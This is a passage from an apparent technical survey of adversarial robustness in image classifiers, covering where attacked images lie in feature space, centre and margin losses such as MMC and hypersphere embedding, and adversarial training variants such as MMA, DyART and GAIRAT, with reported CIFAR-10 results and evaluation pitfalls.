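A short feature vector also has a small margin. If the classifier has no offsets, halving the vector halves its distance to every boundary without changing the predicted class. An image's feature vector can therefore point in nearly the same direction as its own class's centre and still be close to a boundary, which a measure based only on angles would not detect.

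### Where attacks leave an image's features

Attacks change the image in pixel space, but their effect on the prediction depends on one direction in feature space. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) shows that if an attack shifts the features by Δz, the score of class j relative to class i changes by (w_j − w_i)·Δz, where w_i and w_j are the weight vectors of the two classes. Movement at right angles to w_j − w_i doesn't change this relative score, so the most efficient shift is along w_j − w_i.

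After neural collapse, the weight vectors line up with the class centres, so this direction runs from the centre of class i to the centre of class j. If an image's features start near the centre of class i and move in this direction, they cross the boundary halfway and then reach the centre of class j. Real attacks only approximate this path, but attacked images near a boundary may differ from those near a wrong class's centre mainly in how far the attack moved them.

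Yousefzadeh found that every attacked test image was closer to a decision boundary than any unaltered training or test image. One test image was 2.49 from the nearest boundary before the attack and 0.0001 from one afterwards. These measurements fit an attack that stops at the boundary. Yousefzadeh names DeepFool as one of the attacks, and it works this way, looking for the shortest path across the nearest boundary and stopping there.

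Roth and colleagues found nearly the opposite on CIFAR-10, where natural images were slightly closer to the nearest boundary (0.27 on average) than attacked images (0.37). They made the attacked images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps like those of the fast gradient sign method while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve*, measured distances to class centroids. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with JSMA, which concentrates its changes on a few influential pixels, and recorded activations from all the layers of a DenseNet. The attack pushed images towards the centroid of the class the network now predicted, and the attacked images ended up closer to that centroid than images of other classes were.

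In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks Through Neural Activations*, Annett, Andersen and colleagues (2021) tracked ImageNet images from layer to layer. Unaltered images generally moved closer to their predicted class's centroid in the later layers, while attacked images tended to move away from theirs.

### Why the measurements disagree

| Study | Attack | Where it measured distance | Result for attacked images |
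|---|---|---|---|
| Yousefzadeh | DeepFool and similar | Final feature space | Almost on the boundary |
| Roth and colleagues | PGD | Pixel space | Slightly farther from the boundary than natural images |
| Granda and colleagues | JSMA | Activations from all layers | Closer to the predicted class's centroid than images of other classes |
| Annett and colleagues | Fast gradient sign, Carlini–Wagner | Two-dimensional projection of each layer | Farther from the predicted class's centroid in later layers |

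Some of the conflict disappears when the distances are compared properly. Roth and colleagues measured in pixel space, where even ordinary images are close to a boundary, so their result doesn't contradict one from the final feature space. An attack can also push an image towards a centroid and still leave it far away. In the example with centres at 4 and −4, a typical image of class A starts about 8 from the centre of B. An attack that moves it only to the boundary reduces that distance to about 4. The image is then much closer to the centre of B than other images of class A are, but still much farther from it than a typical image of class B.

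The best evidence on the type of attack comes from *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, in which Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) ran four attacks on the same networks. At every hidden layer, they found each attacked image's nearest neighbours among training images of the correct class and the wrongly predicted class, then counted how many came from each.

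After several layers of the CIFAR-10 network, almost all the neighbours of images attacked with PGD came from the wrong class. Two other attacks, including the Carlini–Wagner attack, searched for the smallest change that would cause an error, and their images often still had more neighbours from the correct class even near the last hidden layer. The network misclassified these images too, because an image can be just across the decision boundary and still have mostly neighbours from the correct class.

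The attacks' stopping rules explain this pattern better than the size of their changes does, although the attacks differ in other ways too. PGD kept searching for the most damaging change within its limit, while the fourth attack, which changed one pixel at a time, stopped as soon as the network made an error. On CIFAR-10, PGD's changes had an average straight-line length of 1.46 in pixel space, compared with 0.21 for Carlini–Wagner. But the fourth attack's changes were larger still, averaging 2.19, and its images had only a slight majority of neighbours from the wrong class.

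The results of Roth and colleagues fit this explanation. They ran a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit just large enough to succeed on almost all images, so a smaller perturbation would have been enough for most of them. On the straight line from the original image to the attacked one, the prediction changed after 43% of the distance on average, so the attack went well past the decision boundary.

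Where attacked examples lie also depends on the layer. In the convolutional MNIST network that Pócoš and colleagues tested, the neighbours of PGD images switched to the wrong class only at the end of the network. Granda and colleagues pooled activations from all layers, so their distances can't be used to tell where in the network the shift took place.

The findings of Annett and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with the others. They reduced each layer to two dimensions with UMAP before measuring anything, and UMAP doesn't preserve distances. Pócoš and colleagues measured distances on MNIST without a projection and found that attacked images moved closer to the wrong class in later layers. The projection is a likely cause of the disagreement, but the two groups also used different datasets and networks.

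### How far a small change can move an image

A network's sensitivity limits how deep into a wrong class's region an attack can push an image. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this limit into a bound. A network has Lipschitz constant L if a change of length ‖δ‖ in the image never changes the network's list of scores by more than L‖δ‖. Let q be the gap between the highest score and the next highest.

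Before the attack, the correct class leads every other class by at least q(clean). Afterwards, the wrong class leads the correct one by at least q(attacked). The gap between those two classes must therefore have changed by at least the sum of the two. With straight-line distances, a gap between two scores can change by at most √2·L‖δ‖, so

q(attacked) ≤ √2·L‖δ‖ − q(clean)

If the clean image had a gap of 0.3 and the change has length 0.5, then with L = 1 the attacked image can have a gap of at most 0.41, so it must lie near the boundary whichever attack produced it. With L = 100, the limit is 70, which rules out very little. Zhang and colleagues say that the bounds available for standard pretrained networks are too loose to be useful, so we can't conclude from this argument that attacked images must be near the boundary in such a network.

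The bound also allows an attack to move an image deeper into the wrong class's region when the clean image has a smaller lead. Attacked versions of borderline examples could therefore end up farthest past the boundary, although the bound is only an upper limit and attacks may not reach it.

For standard networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate L separately around each image and flag any image whose scores are consistent with an attack. On a standard VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, with changes of length up to 0.5, one version of their detector also flagged 93.6% of clean images. By this test, nearly all clean images were close enough to a boundary to be flagged as attacked. With adversarial training, the detector flagged 32.2% of clean images and still caught at least 99% of attacked ones.

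The reconstructions by Teterwak and colleagues also suggest that sensitivity matters. The generator for a robustly trained network still produced recognisable versions of the original images after they were attacked. For an ordinary network, the reconstruction of an attacked fire engine changed colour and shape and was no longer recognisable as a fire engine. Only a few images were compared, and by eye, but the result is what one would expect if the same attack moves features farther in a more sensitive network.

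### When clean errors and attacked images share a region

Misclassified clean images and attacked images overlap in feature space when they lie at similar distances past the same decision boundary. An attack that stops as soon as the prediction changes, such as DeepFool, leaves images near the boundary, among the borderline clean errors. An attack that continues past that point can leave them near the centre of a wrong class, among the confident clean errors. DeepFool images will therefore usually be far from confident clean errors.

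Even near a boundary, hard and attacked examples may overlap only roughly. The image of the bird between the wires was 0.37 from the boundary, thousands of times farther than the attacked image at 0.0001. Yousefzadeh found that a simple distance threshold caught every attacked image in the experiment, but noted that attacks might be designed to stay far from the boundary. An attack would only need to continue a little after the prediction changes to get past such a threshold.

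A high score for a wrong class doesn't guarantee that an image is near that class's centre. Pócoš and colleagues made noise patterns that their networks assigned to a class with at least 95% confidence, yet the features of these patterns were well separated from those of real test images at every layer. But the features of attacked photographs were mixed in with those of ordinary test images, though less so towards the last layers.

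Further changes can also affect images in the same region differently. When Roth and colleagues added random noise to attacked images, the network's scores tended to shift back towards the original class, whereas the scores for natural images didn't shift in a consistent direction. A detector based on this difference flagged 99.1% of PGD images and 0.2% of clean images on one CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 3.8% of clean test images. If the detector was run on the full clean test set, it flagged at most about one in 19 of the misclassified images, so noise didn't affect most of them as it did attacked images. When the attack was adapted to the detector, the detection rate fell to 71.4% and the share of clean images flagged rose to 4.5%.

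## What do centre and margin losses do to hard examples?

Features gather around their class centres if ordinary training continues for long enough. Centre and margin losses are designed to produce this arrangement, or something close to it, from the start. They do this by changing how strongly each training image influences the network.

Training changes a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to a feature vector z points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so training pulls z the opposite way, and a longer gradient means a stronger pull. But training can only move z by changing the weights, which also moves the features of other images.

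### The pull of each loss

The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class y. Its gradient is

∂L/∂z = Σ_k (p_k − 1[k = y]) w_k

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. For an image labelled A in a problem with only two classes, the pull works out as p_B(w_A − w_B). Its direction never changes, and its strength depends on the probability given to the wrong class.

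The centre loss is ½‖z − μ_y‖², where z is an example's feature vector and μ_y is the centre of its labelled class. Its gradient with respect to z is z − μ_y, so it pulls z straight towards μ_y with a strength equal to the distance between them.

The table applies both formulas to the ten images from the earlier example, treating them as training images.

| Image labelled A | Cross-entropy pull | Centre-loss pull |
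|---|---|---|
| Each of eight typical images | 0.0000000000005 | 0.36 |
| Borderline example | 0.67 | 3.70 |
| Confident clean error | 8.00 | 7.70 |

Both losses pull hardest on the hardest image. The scale of each column depends on the weight chosen for that loss, so the useful comparison is within each column. Cross-entropy pulls the borderline example only a twelfth as hard as the confident error, while the centre loss pulls it about half as hard.

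The centre loss also keeps pulling on easy images. The eight typical ones account for a fifth of its total pull, compared with practically none under cross-entropy.

The losses also differ on extreme errors. In this example, cross-entropy's pull can't exceed 8, the distance between the two weight vectors, however badly the network misclassifies the image. The centre loss's pull has no upper limit.

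Neither gradient depends on why an image is hard. If the confident error is a photograph of a B mislabelled as A, the centre loss pulls it towards A's centre more strongly than it pulls any correctly labelled image.

### Centre loss and fixed centres

Wen and colleagues introduced the centre loss for face recognition in 2016. The network learns the centres by updating them from the features of each batch of images. This loss doesn't work alone, because the network could reduce it to zero by placing every feature vector and centre at the origin. Researchers therefore add it to cross-entropy, which keeps the classes apart.

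Nguyen and colleagues warn more generally that a loss that only compacts classes, or only separates them, can have trivial solutions that don't improve the classifier. Their loss does both. They define a class's dispersion as the largest distance between the features of any two of its training images, so one hard example can determine the dispersion of a whole class.

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) avoided the trivial solution by fixing the centres before training. Its Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss has the same formula as the centre loss but needs no cross-entropy. All the centres lie at the same distance from the origin, 10 in the main experiments, with the angles between them as wide as possible. Three centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, any two centres are about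 96 degrees and 14.9 units apart. Ordinary training approaches the same kind of arrangement under neural collapse.

Pang and colleagues expected compact classes to make a network more robust. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that robust learning needs more training data than ordinary learning. They couldn't add images, but they could pack the features of the existing ones more densely. Under the MMC loss, training images with loss C lie on a sphere of radius √(2C) around their centre, and the density of features there is proportional to

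N_k · p_k(C) / C^((d−1)/2)

Here N_k is the number of training images in class k, p_k(C) describes how common a loss of C is among them, and d is the number of features. With 64 features, halving the loss of a group of images makes the group about three billion times denser. By the same formula, a hard training image that is still far from its centre has almost no close neighbours, so it gains little from the dense region.

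Equal spacing also doesn't reflect how similar the classes are. The cat centre is as far from the dog centre as from the truck centre, although cats and dogs share many more borderline examples. Pang and colleagues accept that equal spacing may not suit datasets such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They propose placing related classes closer together, or letting each centre move a little from its fixed position, but don't test either idea.

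### Squared error and wrong labels

The MMC loss squares the distance to the centre, which gives outliers a lot of influence. The Huber loss squares distances only up to a chosen limit and grows linearly beyond it, so its pull stops increasing at that limit. With a limit of 1, the pulls in the ten-image example would be 0.36 for each typical image and 1 for each of the two hard ones. Using the unsquared distance would give every image a pull of 1.

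Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the Huber loss and the plain distance cope better with outliers and wrong labels, but they prefer squared error for two reasons. They regard the training data in their classification tasks as clean and reliable, and on such data squared error gives high accuracy and trains faster. They also expect attacked images to behave like outliers during adversarial training, and they want the network to pay more attention to outliers in that setting.

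The first reason is plausible for CIFAR-10, which has few wrong labels, but less so for ImageNet. If ImageNet's training labels are anywhere near as bad as its validation labels, much of the gradient from squared error would push images towards the wrong centre. The second reason has a similar weakness, because squared error does not distinguish an attacked image from a mislabelled one.

### Angular margins and feature normalisation

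Face-recognition researchers also developed losses that use angles instead of distances. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, added three parts of these losses to adversarial training. They scale every feature vector to length 1, do the same to every weight vector, and require the labelled class to win by a margin during training. The scores are then

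labelled class: s(cos θ_y − m)

any other class: s · cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between the features and class k's weight vector, s is a fixed scale and m is the margin. They call this an additive angular margin, although it reduces the cosine. ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition loss, adds the margin to the angle itself.

Suppose that s is 15 and m is 0.2, and that an image's features have a cosine of 0.6 with the correct weight vector and 0.5 with a rival's. Without the margin, the network gives the correct class a probability of 82%. With the margin, the probability used in training drops to 18%, and the image's gradient is about 4.5 times as large. The network already classifies the image correctly, but training treats it as an error until its cosine with the correct class exceeds the rival's by more than 0.2.

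An angular margin acts mainly on borderline examples. If an image's cosines are 0.9 with the true class and 0 with the wrong class, the wrong class's probability stays below 0.01% with or without the margin. If they are 0.2 and 0.7, the image is a confident error, and the wrong class's probability is above 99.9% even without the margin. The centre loss, by contrast, pulls confident errors hardest.

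Feature normalisation, which scales the features to length 1, also shifts training effort towards hard examples. Without it, the network can keep reducing an easy image's loss just by lengthening its feature vector. Pang and colleagues argue that training therefore spends too much effort on easy images and too little on hard ones. With normalisation, the network can reduce the loss only by turning the vector.

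Normalisation also makes the pull on the feature vector before scaling inversely proportional to that vector's length. If two vectors are at the same angles but one is half as long, the shorter one gets twice the pull. The vectors of hard examples tend to grow more slowly than those of easy examples, so normalisation should strengthen the pull on hard examples.

The MMC loss instead discourages long vectors by penalising distance from the class centre. A feature vector of length 50 that points exactly at its own centre is still 40 units beyond it, which gives a loss of 800. The network therefore can't keep lengthening the vectors of easy images, but their lengths can still vary, unlike with full normalisation.

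### Do hard test images move too?

These losses act only on training images. A network can bring a hard training image to its class centre by learning something general about the class or by memorising that image. If it memorises an unusual cat, the features of a similar cat in the test set may still be close to those of dogs. Feldman and Zhang found linked pairs of training and test images, which make this a realistic concern.

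Clean accuracy gives an indirect check on whether the MMC loss moves hard test images to their own class centres. If it moved many of them, the network should make fewer errors than one trained with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the Pang group's MMC network classified 92.7% of test images correctly, slightly below the 92.9% for cross-entropy.

An MMC network predicts the class with the nearest centre, and its centres are fixed 14.9 apart, so a misclassified image must be at least 7.45 from its own centre. About 730 of the 10,000 test images were at least that far away, although training pulled every training image towards its centre.

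Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018), in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, also found that adding the centre loss to cross-entropy rarely improved accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell in five of their six combinations of CIFAR dataset and network, by between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points. It rose only for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, from 75.1% to 76.9%.

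None of these results shows whether memorisation is the reason, because they measure accuracy over a whole test set and don't compare where a hard training image and a similar test image lie in feature space. Ordinary training leaves test images more scattered than training images. For centre losses, researchers could test memorisation directly with Feldman and Zhang's pairs, by training networks with and without the training image in each pair and measuring how far the test image lies from the centre of its class.

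### MMC under stronger attacks

The MMC loss at first seemed to make networks much more robust without adversarial training. Pang and colleagues reported this for a ResNet-32 network on CIFAR-10 under PGD, a repeated-step attack. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255 and aimed for any wrong class.

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after 10 attack steps | Accuracy after 50 attack steps |
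|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Centre loss with cross-entropy | 92.8% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| MMC with randomly placed centres | 92.3% | 29.2% | 18.4% |
| MMC | 92.7% | 36.0% | 24.8% |

Pang and colleagues had adapted the attack to their loss, so that it pushed an image's features away from their class centre instead of raising the cross-entropy. But features can move away from their centre without reaching another class. In the ten-image example, moving from (4, 0) to (10, 0) puts an image 6 units from A's centre and deeper inside A's region.

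Their appendix recommends a different attack objective, which compares an image's distance to its own class centre with its distance to the nearest rival centre. They used it in their Carlini–Wagner attack, which needed changes with an average length of only 0.17 to fool the MMC network, compared with 0.07 for cross-entropy and between 0.63 and 0.85 for adversarially trained networks. In hindsight, this was a sign that the MMC network was much easier to attack than the PGD results suggested.

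In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen published defences, including MMC, and bypassed them all. They list two changes that mattered for MMC: a better attack objective and different methods of optimising it.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. They tested an MMC network with 93.52% clean accuracy and found that its robust accuracy was 0.00% under AutoAttack, compared with the 31.4% originally reported. The 31.4% figure matches the deeper ResNet-110 network in the MMC paper, not the ResNet-32 in the table.

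Of the four attacks on this network, one that raised the cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, one that used no gradients left it at 35.82%, and two that each tried nine specific wrong classes reduced it to zero. Accuracy probably stayed high under the first attack because MMC's scores are far apart. If the network uses the distances directly as scores, the probabilities of the wrong classes for an image at its class centre can be so small that a computer rounds them to zero. The cross-entropy gradient then disappears too, and the attack has no direction to follow.

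Adversarial training with the MMC loss still produced a robust network when re-tested, but robust accuracy fell from the 55.0% first reported to 43.48%, with clean accuracy at 80.89%. In the same evaluation, a well-known network that used ordinary adversarial training reached 44.04% robust and 87.14% clean accuracy. The networks differ in more than their losses, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of MMC, but it shows no sign of a benefit.

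Earlier claims that the ordinary centre loss improves robustness also look doubtful. Agarwal and colleagues reported that it raised ResNet18's accuracy under PGD from 0.81% to 29.26%. Pang and colleagues later measured only 4.3% with a different network and attack settings. Agarwal's results also varied widely between attacks. A DenseNet trained with the centre loss scored 23.91% under PGD but 0.18% under Carlini–Wagner.

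Hypersphere embedding also lost most of its apparent advantage. In a 2020 study by Pang and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 51.63% to 57.59% under a 500-step PGD attack. Under an attack aimed at the network's features, the gain was only half a point. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with AutoAttack on ResNet-18. Hypersphere embedding lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.20% to 47.29% and raised it on CIFAR-100 from 24.98% to 25.73%.

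### Learned prototypes

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues developed a newer form of centre loss for adversarial training. Each class has a learned vector, called a prototype, that is both its centre and its weight vector in the classifier. The loss combines cross-entropy with a squared-distance penalty that pulls examples towards the correct prototype. It also pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival and encourages similar predictions for clean and attacked versions of an image.

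For hard examples, the squared term pulls harder than cross-entropy. With the CIFAR-10 settings, if an image's features lie at a wrong class's prototype, the squared term pulls them towards the correct one four times as hard as cross-entropy does. Only clean images update the prototypes, so attacked images don't affect them. Mislabelled clean images still pull on the prototypes, and they pull harder the farther away their features are.

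On CIFAR-10, this method reached 84.63% clean accuracy and 49.18% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.78% and 48.20% for ordinary adversarial training. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, reached 49.00% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 1.9 points over ordinary adversarial training and robust accuracy by 0.4, which left it slightly below hypersphere embedding. These are small gains over methods already fairly robust, and some may come from the other parts of the loss.

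The same experiments show that compact classes don't guarantee robustness. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues divided the spread of features within classes by the spread between classes, so a lower ratio means more compact, better separated classes. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ratio was 0.059 for their method and 0.082 for ordinary adversarial training. It was lowest, at 0.029, for a network with no adversarial training, and AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

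### Classifying by distance

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) has the network choose the class with the nearest centre instead of the one with the highest standard score. Wang argues that the standard scores are more sensitive because a small shift in the features usually changes them by a larger percentage than it changes the distances to the centres.

This holds for some images in the ten-image example but not others. For the borderline example, a shift of 0.36 can change the standard score for class A by 120% and the distance to A's centre by about 10%. For a typical image, the same shift can change the standard score by about 9% and the distance by 100%. The two methods still choose the same class at every point in this example, so we can't judge how robust the decision is from a percentage change in one score. Wang acknowledges that the effect on the network's final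 prediction is still an open question.

Simple distance-based classifiers do poorly when there are many classes, so Wang combines one with a standard classifier. The method computes one set of class centres from a running average over the training images, using their true labels, and another from the current batch, grouping images by the class that the standard classifier predicts. A learned layer mixes the two sets, and the final prediction is the class with the nearest mixed centre.

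If a cat is the only image in a batch that the standard classifier labels as a dog, the batch centre for dogs is that cat's own feature vector, so this clean error lies exactly at the wrong class's batch centre, however unusual its features are. Wang trained with batches of 64, so this should be common on ImageNet, where a batch can't include most of the 1,000 classes. The running averages partly offset this, but an image's prediction can still depend on which other images are in its batch.

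Wang added this classifier to existing adversarially trained networks and fine-tuned it. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 1.6 to 5.6 points across four networks, while clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The strongest of the four went from 74.1% to 76.4% robust accuracy and from 93.7% to 91.9% clean accuracy. The gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller, from 0.4 to 1.8 points.

These gains are hard to verify because the classifier is difficult to attack properly. A tiny change to an image can switch the standard classifier's prediction, which abruptly moves the batch centres, and the attack then follows a gradient that no longer applies. Wang reports that a version using only batch centres looked robust for this reason but wasn't. Wang therefore attacked the standard classifier and a smoothed version of the full model, then tested the resulting images on the unsmoothed model. Wang also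 attacked the unsmoothed model directly with a method that needs no gradients.

The evaluation was also less thorough than a standard AutoAttack run. It used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and 40 attack steps instead of 100, and it left out FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Wang estimates that these shortcuts raised scores by about half a point, and the original networks went through the same tests. But a shared evaluation is only fair if the attacks work equally well on both classifiers, and FAB was one of the two attacks that reduced the MMC network's accuracy to zero.

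## Do hard examples help or harm robust training?

In adversarial training, an attack alters each training image to make the network perform as badly as possible, and the network then learns from the altered image. Networks trained this way keep much more of their accuracy under strong attacks than networks trained with centre losses alone. But hard images cause problems in adversarial training, and researchers disagree about whether to give them more or less weight.

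### The worst case around each image

For each training image x with label y, adversarial training works on the loss

max L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, and ε is the largest change allowed. Training adjusts the network weights to minimize the average of this worst-case loss. Researchers usually approximate the maximum with several steps of PGD.

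The network should give the same label to every point within a distance ε of a training image. If the image's input margin is larger than ε, this whole region is on the correct side of the decision boundary. A borderline example can have an input margin smaller than ε, in which case its region crosses the boundary. The attack finds a point on the far side, so the network trains on this misclassified point even though it classifies the original image correctly.

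*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in a linear classifier that acts directly on the input. The classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 1/(1 + e^d) for an image on the correct side of the boundary at distance d, and an attack of size ε reduces that distance to d − ε. With ε = 1, the probability rises from 1.8% to 4.7% for an easy image at distance 4. For a hard image at distance 0.5, it rises from 38% to 62%, and the prediction changes.

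They also measured the effect on CIFAR-10, with limits of 0, 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255. As the limit grew, the average EL2N score, which measures the size of the network's error, barely changed for the 10,000 easiest training images but rose significantly for the 10,000 hardest.

### A separate limit for each image

A fixed perturbation limit can fail to protect a borderline example at all. Suppose the example's input margin is 2/255 and the limit is 8/255. Training lowers the loss at a point 8/255 away, well past the boundary. The loss can fall because the network becomes less confident in its wrong answer there, even if the boundary moves closer to the image, for instance to 1/255.

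*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proved a general version of this. A training step that lowers the worst-case loss cannot shrink the input margin when ε equals that margin. When ε is smaller, the step raises a lower bound on the margin. When ε is larger, it raises only an upper bound, so the margin may shrink.

Their solution, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, uses a different perturbation size for each image. It minimises

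Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) over correctly classified images + β Σ L(x, y) over misclassified images

where d(x) is the input margin, d_max is a chosen target and β balances the two parts. For each correctly classified image, the method runs PGD and then searches along the direction it found for the point where the prediction changes. Lowering the loss at the nearest such point pushes the boundary away from the image. The method stops doing this once the margin reaches d_max. It trains on misclassified images without attacking them, since they need to cross the boundary before they can have any margin to widen.

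Ding and colleagues tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images. By the end of training, 37.8% had input margins below 0.05 under ordinary adversarial training, compared with 20.4% under MMA training. Both figures include misclassified images, which they count as having zero margin. The ordinary adversarial training also used a large fixed limit on perturbations, an L2 norm of 2.5, which is five times the limit in the CIFAR-10 tests by Zhang and colleagues. A smaller limit would probably have left fewer images with margins below 0.05.

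The wider margins made little difference at the usual attack size. Under attacks of 8/255, an MMA network with a target of 32/255 reached 47.2% robust accuracy, compared with 46.5% for ordinary adversarial training with a limit of 8/255. TRADES reached 52.9% with similar clean accuracy. Under attacks of 16/255, the MMA network did better than ordinary adversarial training, with 18.9% compared to 12.3%. All these figures come from PGD attacks, some transferred from other networks, and AutoAttack might give lower ones.

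MMA training was much less sensitive than ordinary adversarial training to a target set too high. Ordinary adversarial training with a limit of 24/255 failed, reaching only 10.9% clean accuracy. When Ding and colleagues raised the limit gradually from zero to 24/255, clean accuracy was 58.4%. This fits their theory, because a small limit early in training is less likely to exceed an image's margin.

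### Large-margin losses, simple and complex

A cheaper approach is to penalise small input margins directly, without running an attack on every image. The large-margin loss, which Elsayed and colleagues proposed in 2018, is

max(0, g − R)

where R is an image's input margin and g is the margin required. It estimates R by dividing the gap between the top two relevant scores by how fast that gap changes as the pixels change:

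R ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖

Here z_y is the score of the labelled class and z_j is the score of a rival class. R is negative for a misclassified image. If g is 8/255, a correctly classified image with R = 2/255 has a loss of 6/255, and a misclassified one with R = −2/255 has a loss of 10/255. The slope of the loss is the same for both, so the misclassified image's higher loss doesn't create a stronger push to correct it.

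DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training), from 2023, is a more complex version. Widening one image's margin can narrow another's, so DyART gives priority to the smallest margins. For margins below g, it replaces the linear penalty with an exponential one, (1/α)·exp(−αR). It also uses the FAB attack to find the boundary more accurately, and its designers derived a better formula for how the margin changes with the network's weights.

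The methods treat the two kinds of hard image differently.

| Method | Correctly classified, small input margin | Misclassified before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | Trains on an attacked version within a fixed limit | Does the same |
| MMA training | Trains at the nearest boundary point it can find | Trains on the unaltered image |
| Large-margin loss | Penalises the shortfall, g − R | Penalises a larger shortfall |
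| DyART | Applies an exponential penalty | Leaves the image out of the margin penalty |

In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) added parts of DyART to the simple loss to find out which ones mattered. They trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and tested it with attacks of up to 8/255. APGD-CE, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, raises the cross-entropy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under APGD-CE | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
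|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Large-margin loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| The same, after a period of ordinary training | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| The same, with the exponential penalty | 85.2% | 26.8% | 0% |
| The same, with 40 times the weight on the margin penalty | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

The simple variants were not robust. The best of them beat DyART by almost 16 points under APGD-CE, but the full AutoAttack suite fooled it on nearly every image. Brooks and colleagues concluded that penalising small margins more heavily is very beneficial, but that conclusion relies on results from APGD-CE, the weaker attack.

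The exponential penalty may not have caused the higher APGD-CE score. Accuracy jumped only when the researchers raised the weight on the margin penalty from 25 to 1,000, and they don't report testing the straight-line penalty at that weight. With their settings (α = 3 and g = 16/255), the exponential penalty is only about 1.2 times as steep at the boundary as at the required margin, assuming R uses the same 0-to-1 pixel scale as g. It therefore gives almost equal priority to every correctly classified image below that margin.

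DyART remained robust under AutoAttack, although its clean accuracy fell by more than 16 points. Brooks and colleagues suspect that its better formula for the margin's gradient explains the robustness. They didn't test DyART without that formula, so this remains a plausible guess.

### More weight for hard images

Two well-known methods keep ordinary adversarial training but give hard images more influence. MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) emphasises images that the network already gets wrong. GAIRAT, from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), emphasises images near the decision boundary. The fewer PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify an image, the more weight that image gets in the loss.

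The argument for GAIRAT is that a network has limited capacity, so training should focus on the images that are easiest to attack. The original results seemed to support this. On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT reached 53.76% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT and made one change to the attack, multiplying the network's scores by 10 before the softmax. This reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 43.89% but weakened the attack against ordinary adversarial training, whose accuracy rose to 52.61%. Across all the reported attacks, GAIRAT's lowest accuracy was 43.27%, compared with 46.08% for ordinary adversarial training.

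Multiplying every score by 10 leaves the network's prediction unchanged but can change the direction in which the attack pushes. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a score of 1, its closest rival 0.8 and the other eight classes 0. Before scaling, the rival has only about 22% of the probability assigned to wrong classes, so the attack pushes towards all nine of them. After scaling, the rival has more than 99% of it, so the attack pushes almost entirely towards the class most likely to overtake the correct one.

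Hitaj and colleagues concluded that GAIRAT made the attack's gradients less useful without making the network more robust. They didn't run AutoAttack, and they retrained without the extra images that had helped an earlier GAIRAT model reach a reported 59% under AutoAttack. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* acknowledges that GAIRAT defends very well against PGD but less well against some other attacks.

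MART shows a smaller gap of the same kind. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, it scored 59.05% under PGD, slightly above TRADES at 58.46%. Under Adaptive Auto Attack, a stronger test, MART fell to 52.19%, below TRADES at 54.08%.

### What a class average leaves out

A newer argument for emphasising hard images concerns class centres. It comes from research on dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few artificial images per class. Some robust versions of distillation compare two centres for each class, the mean features of its clean images and the mean features of their attacked versions, and train to bring them together:

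Σ_c ‖mean(clean features of class c) − mean(attacked features of class c)‖²

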